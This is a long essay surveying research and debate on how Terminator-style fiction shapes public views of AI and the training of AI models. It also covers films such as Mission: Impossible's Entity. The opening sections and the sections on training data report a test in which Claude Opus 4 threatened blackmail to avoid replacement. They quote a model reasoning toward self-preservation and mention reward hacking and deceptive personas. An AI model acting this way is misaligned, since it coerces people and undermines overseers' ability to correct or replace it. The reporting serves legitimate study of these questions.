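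In May 2025 supporters of this view gained an example from a real AI model. Fortune (2025) reported a test in which the AI company Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in an invented company with access to email. The emails indicated that another system was about to replace the model, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic later found similar behavior in other companies' models.

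Anthropic had arranged the test so that blackmail was an obvious way for the model to avoid being replaced, and the model had no real power over anyone. The test shows that a capable system can act to prevent its replacement when the circumstances encourage it, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use or that people would fail to stop it.

The philosopher Toby Ord has described how two 1998 asteroid films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, drew wide attention at about the time that asteroid tracking won lasting support from both American parties. Skluug thinks AI campaigners are wasting a similar opportunity. Ord was not optimistic that other risks could repeat the success, and asteroids had an advantage because astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994.

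As a compromise, Yglesias proposes that researchers asked about *The Terminator* say "Basically!" and then explain that the worry is about Skynet's decision, not about androids in the street. He adds that more people will watch a film than read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he admits he skimmed.

### An easy target for skeptics

Piper worried that people who think of a time traveler saving humanity from gun-toting robots will find the whole subject ridiculous. Yudkowsky had made the point more forcefully in 2007, arguing that someone who wanted to corrupt the debate could hardly do better than to make everyone start by refuting *The Terminator*.

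The Terminator image is a danger because skeptics can refute it without addressing any argument that serious people have made. The BBC article that Yglesias discusses compares the effect of *The Terminator* to that of *Jaws* on people's views of sharks. It quotes Edward Grefenstette, then a scientist at Facebook AI Research, on the fear of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI: "The reality is, that's not going to happen." Most of the supporting evidence, as Yglesias describes it, is that programs which play Go or recognize faces are narrow. That was true, but it is little evidence about a more general system built later. A reader could finish such an article believing that an expert had resolved the alignment problem, though it had rebutted only the film's scenario. The defense officials who dismissed "the Skynet thing" in front of Russell and his colleagues made the same mistake about autonomous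 weapons.

Skluug replies that if AI risk does resemble the film, denying it to avoid embarrassment is dishonest. The denial is also likely to fail, because a speaker who says "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then describes machines killing everyone will leave the audience confused or suspicious. People find the film silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, and the researchers' argument includes that possibility however they word it.

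Both sides are guessing about audiences, and they may be thinking of different ones. The comparison could interest a voter who has never heard of alignment and put off an engineer or official who has. Yglesias goes further and argues that if the films irritate complacent researchers, that is good evidence that worried researchers should embrace them. That doesn't follow, since an image can irritate people because it is misleading. Avoiding the film is safer with specialists, who already have the words to discuss the problem without it.

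### Extinction talk and the AI companies

A different group of critics objects to talk of extinction from films and researchers alike. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, responded that "fearmongering and AI hype" were overshadowing existing harms. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

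An editorial in the journal *Nature* that June, headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", explained how companies might benefit from such talk. If AI looks all-powerful, countries will race to have it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Executives and technologists also dominate the discussion, because they seem to be the only people who understand the danger, and the people AI is already harming are not heard.

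The critics were not writing about cinema, but the films can strengthen their argument, because a story about a rebellious machine puts the blame on the machine. By the end of *Age of Ultron*, hardly anyone is asking about Stark's decisions. A company would naturally rather have the public discuss what its product might someday want than the company's own recent actions.

Some evidence fits the suspicion that companies find frightening stories useful. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail test was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk. The researcher presumably meant this as public education, but a critic could fairly answer that the company had staged a scene from a film and released it as a finding about its own product.

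But commercial interest can't explain where the argument came from. Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines in the 1960s, and Bostrom's survey and Yudkowsky's essay appeared years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yudkowsky has since called for an end to large training runs, which would ruin the companies that supposedly gain from his warnings. The critics' case is stronger on who gets attention and money now than on whether the danger is real. Researchers have since run experiments to test their claim that talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms.

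### Stories as training data

Until about 2025, researchers argued about how the Terminator image affected human audiences. Some then began to ask how stories about hostile AI affect AI systems themselves.

In pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the internet. In post-training, they teach it to behave as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes discussions of HAL and Skynet, along with essays by people who worry about them. If most of the AIs in that text lie and resist shutdown, a model that must act as "an AI" might do the same because that is how the text usually continues. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

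Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the case in a March 2025 post, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He wanted someone to build a dataset and measure existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then have an AI company try the best ones on a large model. In Transformer's article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he called the idea "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

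Turner had been struck by how closely the misbehavior of real models matched earlier predictions. The predictions may have been correct, researchers may find only the behavior they look for, or the models may have learned the behavior from the predictions.

The early examples mostly involve research papers, not fiction. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that training a model on documents about reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) made the model do it. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's studies, probably because the study's transcripts were public. If the effect is real, people who write about AI safety may have contributed to it at least as much as screenwriters have.

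### The alignment pretraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including mentions of evil machines such as HAL, which cut about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

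The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of these situations. The researchers used the other 1,503, which no documents covered, to test whether any effect spread.

| What the model read | Bad choices, matched situations | Bad choices, held-out situations | Matched situations, after post-training |
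|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives results when the researchers also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The second row is the best evidence that existing text about AI does some harm, since removing it lowered the rate of bad choices in both sets of situations. In the third row, billions of extra words about misbehaving AI raised the rate by only six points, much less than the hypothesis would suggest, and not at all in the held-out situations. After post-training, that model made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad documents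 only in the last 1% of training, the rate rose to 73.5% and was still 42.6% after post-training.

Adding good examples had the largest effect, larger than removing the bad ones. Many of the good documents showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so the model learned about the harmful option as well as the refusal.

The model that read ordinary text scored barely better than the 50% expected by chance, which could reflect confusion as much as hostility. The artificial documents closely resembled the test, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied by luck.

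In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include admirable AIs, giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast AI companion, and added these to the training text. The novels helped much less than the plain documents. The researchers think this may be because most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters. The same might apply to stories about villains, but they didn't test that.

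### Anthropic blames science fiction

In May 2026 Anthropic offered an explanation for the blackmail in *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was what the training had left out. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had used ordinary conversations, so the model hadn't learned how to behave when acting on its own with access to email. It treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved the way it had learned in pretraining that AIs behave in such stories. Claude "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories", they wrote.

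A related test about sabotaging cancer research gave them some support for this. The model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of the character that Anthropic had trained. They also trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well. These stories didn't mention blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on the stories together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Fiction worked better here than it did for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because the models were more capable or because the stories described the AI's reasons at length.

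None of this shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. Training on good stories can improve a model whatever made it misbehave, and Anthropic did not train a version of Claude without the bad stories for comparison. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person with an ethical dilemma also worked very well, but that does not show that a lack of such conversations caused the blackmail.

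The claim became stronger as news outlets repeated it. Anthropic's post on X, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes from a TechCrunch report, named the original source as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The headline on Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, went further by blaming stories, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) blamed a genre. All three headlines and the sentence on X omit the technical post's main finding, a gap in Anthropic's own safety training.

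The older explanation also persists. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that AIs in fiction behave badly for the same reason real ones would, because resisting shutdown helps them get what they want. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that chose blackmail and whose reasoning would fit Colossus. It argued from its goal of serving American interests to self-preservation, writing that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". The model might have worked out this argument itself or copied it from characters who reason that way, and it's impossible to tell which from the words alone. The distinction matters because better training text could prevent imitation, but a more capable system might reach the same conclusion without any stories to copy.

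OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also warns that depictions of people losing control of malicious AI could shape AI agents' beliefs about how AIs are expected to behave.

All this evidence concerns text about AI in general. Tice and colleagues' filter removed text about HAL together with news reports and technical discussion, and nobody has trained one model with film plots and another without them. The influence may not depend on stories about machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that were trained on 6,000 stories about human characters and then showed the characters' traits in ordinary conversation, including preferences that the stories had conveyed only through body language. The models picked up more traits from characters who resembled an AI assistant. If the same holds for film characters, a polite and helpful computer such as HAL would be a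 worse influence on models than a silent, armed android.

Some people who write frightening scenarios see no reason to stop. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, called its own writing "a drop in the ocean" beside the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AIs. It thought the benefit of getting people to think about the future outweighed any harm. If the effect turns out to matter, the group would have companies clean their training data, since nobody could organize the whole world to stop discussing the subject. The small effect of the added bad documents in Tice and colleagues' main experiment supports the claim that a few more stories matter little. The proposal to clean training data is sound in any case, because a company can choose its model's training data but has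 no control over which films Hollywood makes.

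## The first measurements of what the films do to viewers, 2012–2022

Researchers on AI risk and their critics argued for years about what the Terminator image does to audiences, but hardly any of them had data. Political scientists began to collect some in 2013 because of a dispute over fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding on each target. Opponents called these weapons "killer robots", and supporters complained that the name got its force from Hollywood.

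### The campaign against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition led by Human Rights Watch, began in April 2013 and called for a ban on the weapons before anyone had built them. Greg McNeal, a Forbes columnist quoted in Duck of Minerva, accused Human Rights Watch of "using scare tactics to simplify and amplify messages" about a complex subject. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin said the coalition's position rested on "pathos" and "hype".

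The political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed their main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She noted that scholars often asserted that popular culture affects global policy but rarely investigated whether it did. Evidence in her earlier article for Good Authority, *The SkyNet factor* (2014), suggests that the films' clearest effect on the campaign was to delay it. A network of scientists and philosophers had raised the issue in 2009 because they doubted that robots could comply with the laws of war, for example by telling soldiers from civilians. Journalists had been comparing military robots to the Terminator since at least 2007, and humanitarian groups turned down the network's requests for help because they feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse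 them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears.

When the groups did take up the cause, they chose the sensational name partly as a defense. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, compared this to Tyrion Lannister's advice in *Game of Thrones* to wear an insult as armor. In its first press release, the campaign said it was not talking about the Terminator, and its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Campaigners spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" when talking to governments and military lawyers.

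Only defenders of autonomous weapons mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in the formal debate at Geneva. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an objective view that would not demonize the weapons. Defense officials later answered Stuart Russell and his colleagues in much the same way.

The press was less restrained, and the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN". Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, attributed most of the science-fiction framing to news media and independent bloggers. She also noticed that jokes about the films, a use neither side had mentioned, eased heated arguments and made people who disagreed about high stakes feel they belonged to the same nerdy group.

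Campaigners knew about the accusation and had good reason to avoid film references in front of a researcher, which weakens Carpenter's account. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) also asked why the uprising became the political symbol, when killer robots on screen vary a great deal and don't always bring about an apocalypse. She suspected that people already worried about the ethics of machines killing on their own. If so, the films gave people an image for a fear they had for other reasons.

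### What a name and a reminder changed

Carpenter tested the accusation of scaremongering in May 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Half answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and half answered the same question about "killer robots". According to Duck of Minerva, the two groups' answers differed only slightly, within the margin of error. Most respondents opposed the weapons under either name, nearly 40% of them strongly. Support for a campaign to ban them was also about the same whether or not the question called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

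Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller study in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarized it for Good Authority. It again used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and its design matches the 2013 survey so closely that it was probably a deeper analysis of the same answers. Respondents said which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, including several with killer robots. Half did this before the questions about weapons, so they had robots from films in mind when they answered those, and the other half did it afterward.

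The label "killer robots" had no significant effect, even after Young and Carpenter adjusted for other influences on opinion. Reminding participants of films had no significant effect across the whole sample either. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and they opposed them more strongly if they had gone through the list of films first. This was true only of the most dedicated fans.

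Young and Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves, not the campaign's language, accounted for most of the public's opposition. The reasons people gave in their own words support this. Most opponents in the 2013 survey cited moral principles, such as the need for human judgment, accountability for mistakes, and the danger that a tyrant could use the machines. Only a few mentioned science fiction. But people don't always know where their opinions come from, so someone could have picked up a distrust of armed robots from *The Terminator* and later defended it with an argument about accountability.

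The null results also have limits. With about 500 people in each half, chance can easily produce a gap of up to six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect. A label could also frighten some people and make others take the subject less seriously, and the two reactions would cancel out in the average. A reader of Carpenter's blog worried that "killer robots" sounded like a comic book, and she replied that she had set out to test both possibilities. The Terminator image may also be so familiar that people think of it whatever the question calls the weapons, in which case neither the name nor the list of films would add much.

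Other information did change people's answers, and a plain military argument seems to have changed them more than a frightening name did. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who ran his own surveys, wrote on Duck of Minerva (2016) that public support for autonomous weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. He and Carpenter disagreed about survey methods but agreed about much of the evidence.

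### Self-reported viewing and random assignment

Young and Carpenter's study combines two kinds of evidence that people easily confuse. The researchers randomly chose who went through the list of films first, so the two halves of the sample were alike, on average, in age, politics, anxiety and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the order of the questions is the cause.

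The heavy viewers had chosen to watch science fiction over many years, and they already differed from other people when the survey began. The films may have taught them to distrust armed machines, or they may have watched the films because they already distrusted such machines. Some other trait, such as a strong interest in technology, may also lead people both to watch science fiction and to think harder about weapons. Statistical adjustment can account only for traits that a survey measures.

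The reminder's effect on fans is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the reminder at random. It suggests that fans judge the weapons more harshly when they have films in mind. But this effect of remembering films could occur whether the films created the distrust or only provided examples of it. The finding also concerns a small subgroup, and the more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely one is to show a difference by chance.

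Another problem with self-reports is that the people who went through the list after the weapons questions had just been thinking about killer robots, which may have helped them remember films on the subject. Researchers have to choose who watches a film to find out how it affects viewers.

### Experiments with films, clips and pictures

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues measured the effect of a full-length film about a robot on its viewers. They randomly assigned students to watch one of two little-known science-fiction films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* follows the friendship between an aging jewel thief with mild dementia and the humanlike robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, follows journalists who interview a man building a time machine. Both films last just under an hour and a half, had the same audience rating, and were equally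 absorbing. After excluding people who already knew either film or didn't complete the second questionnaire, the researchers had 56 participants, 41 of them women, with an average age of 21.

The participants watched in groups and then answered questions on five-point scales. Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a robot could do for an elderly person, by a full point on average. Two weeks after this single viewing, they answered again online, and the difference was still 0.97 points.

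The film did not clearly change viewers' willingness to use such a robot. Their willingness was 0.16 points higher than the control group's just after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because the sample was small, the first result is compatible with anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds.

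Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect. The film gave people a clearer idea of robots. People with a clearer idea tended to feel that robots fitted their principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the first link comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations between questionnaire answers, so they have the same weakness as self-reported viewing. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may also put some people off, which would explain why the overall effect was so small. They acknowledge that the experiment may have been too small to detect an overall effect.

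*Robot and Frank* also has no rogue machine. Appel and colleagues expected that a film showing technology as a dangerous product of human arrogance might produce more negative results, but they did not test one. If a film's main effect is to give viewers a clearer idea of robots, *The Terminator* might leave them with an equally lasting idea of a much worse robot.

Other experiments they review suggest how far such a picture might affect beliefs about the real world. Rapp and colleagues found that people used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from ordinary stories. In an experiment by Mara and Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than did people who read a factual leaflet about it. A story can therefore make a machine seem less threatening, at least if the robot in it is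 harmless.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, a genre that includes *The Hunger Games*. In one, participants read passages and watched film clips from a dystopian series, while a control group saw none. Across all three experiments, dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. The stories did not reduce trust in government or people's sense that they could influence politics, although critics of the genre had generally expected them to.

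The villain in such stories is usually a government, so it's uncertain whether the result extends to films about machines. But some of those films have a similar moral structure. *Terminator 2*, for example, puts the audience on Sarah Connor's side when she helps destroy Miles Dyson's laboratory. The result suggests that researchers who measure only fear of AI might miss a change in what viewers think people are justified in doing about it.

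The experiment that came closest to the rogue superintelligence genre, published by Bingaman and colleagues in 2021, used still pictures. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes the result. Participants saw images of either menacing AI, including Skynet and Ultron, or harmless helper robots. They also received a description of AI as either a tool of progress or a Pandora's box, a technology that unleashes uncontrollable dangers. Support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful description with the friendly robots, and lowest among those who got the alarming description with the menacing images. The pictures seem to have worked by reinforcing the description that came with them.

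None of these experiments measured what people believed about AI after watching a whole film about a rogue machine, so the question people had argued over since 2007 remained open. Most of the available evidence came from surveys.

### Surveys of Americans in 2020

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States, with quotas for age, education and gender. Asked what AI can do, 624 people chose replacing human jobs, 532 chose surveillance, and only 228, or 19%, chose taking over the world. Many were still familiar with the imagery of the darker films. Asked to choose from a list the images of AI that came to mind, 527 chose killer robots, though more, 647, chose helpful robots.

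About as many people said they got information about AI from entertainment as from the news. Those who got it from entertainment were no more likely than anyone else to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

Nader and colleagues did find a link between considering AI in entertainment realistic and thinking AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who considered it realistic, 24% thought a takeover was possible, compared with 19% of the 175 who considered it unrealistic. With groups this small, the gap could be chance. The study reports the link as statistically significant, probably because the test also included people with no opinion about realism. Even if the link is real, the belief could come first, since somebody who already expects a machine takeover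 will find *The Terminator* more realistic.

People who found AI in entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, less worried about jobs and surveillance, and much more likely to think they could feel affection for an AI. This would be surprising if believing films simply made people afraid. The researchers suggest that people learn about AI takeovers and romances from films, and about jobs and privacy from the news.

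Viewers also found the AI in some films more realistic than in others. Among respondents, 51% considered the AI in *I, Robot* realistic, compared with 44% for *2001*, 35% for the *Terminator* series and 29% for *The Matrix*. The films and series rated more realistic tended to give a mixed picture of AI.

Before the survey, the researchers held discussions with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin and showed them clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001* and *Age of Ultron*. Only one participant considered an AI doomsday realistic, and that person thought it would look nothing like the films. Correcting *The Terminator*, the participant described a machine "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" that would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimize some product. This is close to Bostrom's scenario of a badly programmed superintelligence.

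Nader and colleagues also report that after the New York police acquired a robot dog in 2020, residents compared it to the machines that hunt people in "Metalhead", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. City council members made the same comparison when they denounced the robot, and the contract ended in April 2021. The comparison gave opponents a vivid argument, but the case doesn't show whether they would have accepted a police robot without the episode.

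Brewer and colleagues were better able to study change because they questioned many of the same people twice. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again that autumn. In the first round, they asked an open-ended question about what came to mind when people thought of AI. Almost half gave general answers about technology, such as robots or computers. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and 13% described AI as a Pandora's box.

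Only 35 of the 1,936 people, fewer than 2%, mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. Another 15 mentioned *I, Robot* or its star, Will Smith, and 10 mentioned HAL or *2001*. Far more people, 527, chose killer robots from Nader and colleagues' list. People recognize the image when someone offers it, but few bring it up unprompted. However, many answers were only a word or two long, and a person who wrote "robot" may have been picturing the Terminator.

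People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as a Pandora's box. Their viewing also did not predict any change in their support for AI between March and the autumn, whereas following technology news predicted a small rise. Brewer and colleagues found that 55% of the news stories they examined presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box.

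Watching science fiction predicted support for AI only in combination with other habits. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model predicted support of 2.89 for science-fiction fans who regularly followed technology news, and 2.30 for people who followed it but didn't watch science fiction. Among fans, it predicted 2.65 for those who never talked about technology and 1.77 for those who often did. The researchers suggest that favorable news makes friendly machines in films more believable, while menacing ones are more interesting to talk about. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses, because the survey did not ask which films people watched or what they said about them. Adding these combinations to the model explained only about one percentage point more of the variation in attitudes.

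Because this study questioned people twice, it can account for their earlier opinions, so it is better than a single survey at ruling out that attitudes came first. It still can't rule out an unmeasured difference between fans and everyone else. Its overall result also seems to conflict with Young and Carpenter's finding about heavy viewers, but they may both be right. A science-fiction fan who likes *Star Trek*'s helpful android and dislikes Skynet could reasonably support AI in general and oppose giving it weapons.

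### Eight countries and British reactions

American data can't show whether people in other countries who grew up with the same Hollywood films reacted the same way. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Across the sample, 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, just behind social media at 45% and television reports at 42%. The researchers also asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind and grouped the answers. The last two columns below come from a separate question about AI's long-term effect on society.

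| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Mostly good for society | Mostly bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 18% | 14% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 21% | 17% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 38% | 7% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 37% | 4% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 51% | 8% |

Worry was more than three times as common in Canada as in India, even though the *Terminator* films are known around the world, so something besides the films must explain much of the difference. South Koreans often mentioned voice assistants and automated homes, so everyday experience may have reduced fiction's influence there. The comparison between countries is rough, because the online samples in Brazil, India and Nigeria were less representative than the others, and survey respondents in India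 are especially likely to give answers they think will please. The study also did not compare the feelings of people who had learned about AI from films with those of people who had not.

Some respondents did refer to films. An Australian thought AI could be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)" or the start of something amazing. An American asked if no one watched films or read science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". The American was using films as evidence, a habit Yudkowsky had complained about twelve years earlier.

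Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal described eight common narratives about AI to people in Britain. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* reports that a strong majority of these narratives caused more concern than excitement. The eight match the four pairs of hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and nonfiction. Only four were fears, so the majority must include at least one hope. Some people apparently find even a successful AI disturbing, perhaps because they doubt that they would share in the benefits. But the survey measured reactions to ideas described by a researcher, and people might have reacted the same way if no film had ever used those ideas.

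### The stories that experts found missing

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report by Cave, Dihal and five other researchers. As Nader and colleagues summarize it, stories about AI tend to give the machine a body and a gender, and to end either with every human desire fulfilled or with humanity enslaved or destroyed. According to the report, such stories could distort research and regulation, but public fear could also be useful. Worries about nuclear energy had helped produce the safety measures that the industry needed, and pressure on AI developers might do the same. The danger was that distrust could spread to the experts, as it had in climate science.

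In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) asked 25 academics, in fields from computing and engineering to literature, which stories about AI dominated public discussion and which were absent. They held the interviews online in the summer of 2020. *The Terminator* was the fictional example the experts mentioned most, followed by HAL. The experts unanimously considered the split between miracle and catastrophe unhelpful, and they blamed the media, science-fiction writers and large technology companies for it.

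The experts wanted stories about ordinary uses of AI that make life slightly easier and that storytellers seldom cover, such as care for the elderly, farming, deliveries and household chores. They also wanted stories by and about people outside Silicon Valley, and about what people hope to get from AI. One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator", because turning everything into embodied robots would be hard and pointless. Others worried about the power of companies that collect data and pursue profit. Several pointed out that films about hostile machines often don't show the designers and operators, which makes it easy to blame the computer for people's decisions. That complaint fits the end of *Age of Ultron* better than *Colossus* or *Ex Machina*, which show the builder throughout.

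Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believe about public stories, not the stories or the public. The experts assumed that the phrase "artificial intelligence" makes people think of the Terminator, but fewer than 2% of Brewer and colleagues' respondents that same year said they thought of it. The experts may have overestimated the film's influence on other people, perhaps because they so often had to answer questions about it.

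Most of them also thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one said human-level AI was more a question for science fiction than something people could realistically expect. Progress since then has made that judgment look much too confident and weakens the argument that stories about very capable machines merely distract from real issues, although stories about everyday uses may still be scarce.

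One expert wondered how attitudes would differ if the robot in *WALL-E* (2008), which cleans up an abandoned Earth, had come before HAL and Skynet. No survey could test this, because almost everyone in these studies already knew the older films. Few could compare those films with AI they had used themselves. In the eight-country survey, only 13% said they had learned about AI from using products that contained it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people soon could make that comparison, and later researchers could interview viewers who talked to AI every day.

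## The Entity, nuclear weapons and President Biden's order, 2023–2025

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the Entity, a rogue AI with no body that does much of its damage by deceiving people. Christopher McQuarrie directed both films and wrote them with Erik Jendresen. The filmmakers thought of the Entity in 2020, after the actor cast as the villain left, and finished shooting the first film in September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the film opened in American theaters in July 2023, the White House was holding meetings with AI companies, and the film looked like a comment on the news.

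### A weapon that escapes

*Dead Reckoning* begins on the Sevastopol, a new Russian stealth submarine. An AI on board tricks the crew into firing a torpedo that comes back and sinks the submarine. Late in the film Denlinger, the US Director of National Intelligence, reveals that the AI began as an American cyberweapon. Its makers meant it to sabotage the submarine to test its abilities, but it went rogue, killed the crew and disappeared into the world's networks.

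Earlier machines in the genre were usually first given a legitimate task, such as running a spaceship or preventing a war. The Entity was first used to get into other people's computers and mislead them, and it continues to do this after it stops taking orders. The film therefore doesn't need a story about a well-meant goal that goes wrong. The Entity's goals are also mostly unclear, apart from its own survival and, by the second film, the end of humanity.

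In Washington, CIA director Eugene Kittridge tells other intelligence chiefs that the Entity can control defense, intelligence and financial networks around the world. It can also predict what its opponents will do, and it uses an assassin named Gabriel to act for it in person. Ethan Hunt, played by Tom Cruise, is an agent of the Impossible Missions Force (IMF), a secret American agency. In Venice, the Entity imitates his colleague Benji's voice over the radio and directs him to the wrong place, where he is drawn into a fight while Gabriel kills his friend Ilsa.

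The Conversation described the film's AI as a threat to "concepts of truth and reality", and noted that the heroes have to go back to physical archives and analogue communication. Buckmaster, in *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain*, praised the Entity for having no human features. The Entity is about as far from the Terminator image as a blockbuster villain has gone, although Hunt still has a human opponent, Gabriel, to fight.

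In *The Final Reckoning*, set two months later, the Entity is taking over one nuclear arsenal after another with the help of a doomsday cult, whose undercover members include a US Navy diver. Within three days it will control them all and start a nuclear war. It shows Hunt visions of the destruction and demands access to a digital bunker in South Africa where it can survive. Any machine that started a nuclear war would need a similar refuge, because its computers depend on buildings and electricity.

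Hunt's team can catch the Entity because it needs a shelter. Luther Stickell, the team's hacker, has written malware called the Poison Pill. Hunt dives to the wreck of the Sevastopol and recovers a module containing the Entity's original source code. When he connects the malware to the module, the Entity flees toward the bunker's mainframe, and Grace, a former thief, traps it in a removable drive just before the missiles launch. The film has its heroes lure the Entity into one place because Turing's remedy, turning off the power, would not have worked on something spread across the internet.

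### Governments that want to own it

The human characters spend most of both films fighting over a key. Its two halves together open the submarine chamber that holds the Entity's source code. Whoever has the code can destroy the Entity or, most characters believe, control it, and nearly all of them want to control it. Denlinger offers the Entity an alliance, and Gabriel kills him. Kittridge tries to buy the key for $100 million. In the sequel, Russian special forces hunt for the wreck, President Erika Sloane orders Hunt to hand over the key, and Kittridge reaches the bunker with armed agents, still hoping to take the Entity for the United States.

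Each government has an understandable reason to want the Entity, since controlling it would let a country read its rivals' secrets, empty their banks and disable their weapons. If one government gave up its chance to own the Entity, another might not, so each would rather compete. This helps the Entity because the only people who could stop it are busy competing with one another. In *Colossus*, two superpowers also build the same machine, but their governments begin working together once they understand what they have done. In *The Final Reckoning*, the danger grows as the deadline approaches, and Sloane has to decide whether to order a preemptive nuclear strike. She refuses. Ordering the strike could have started the war before the Entity was ready.

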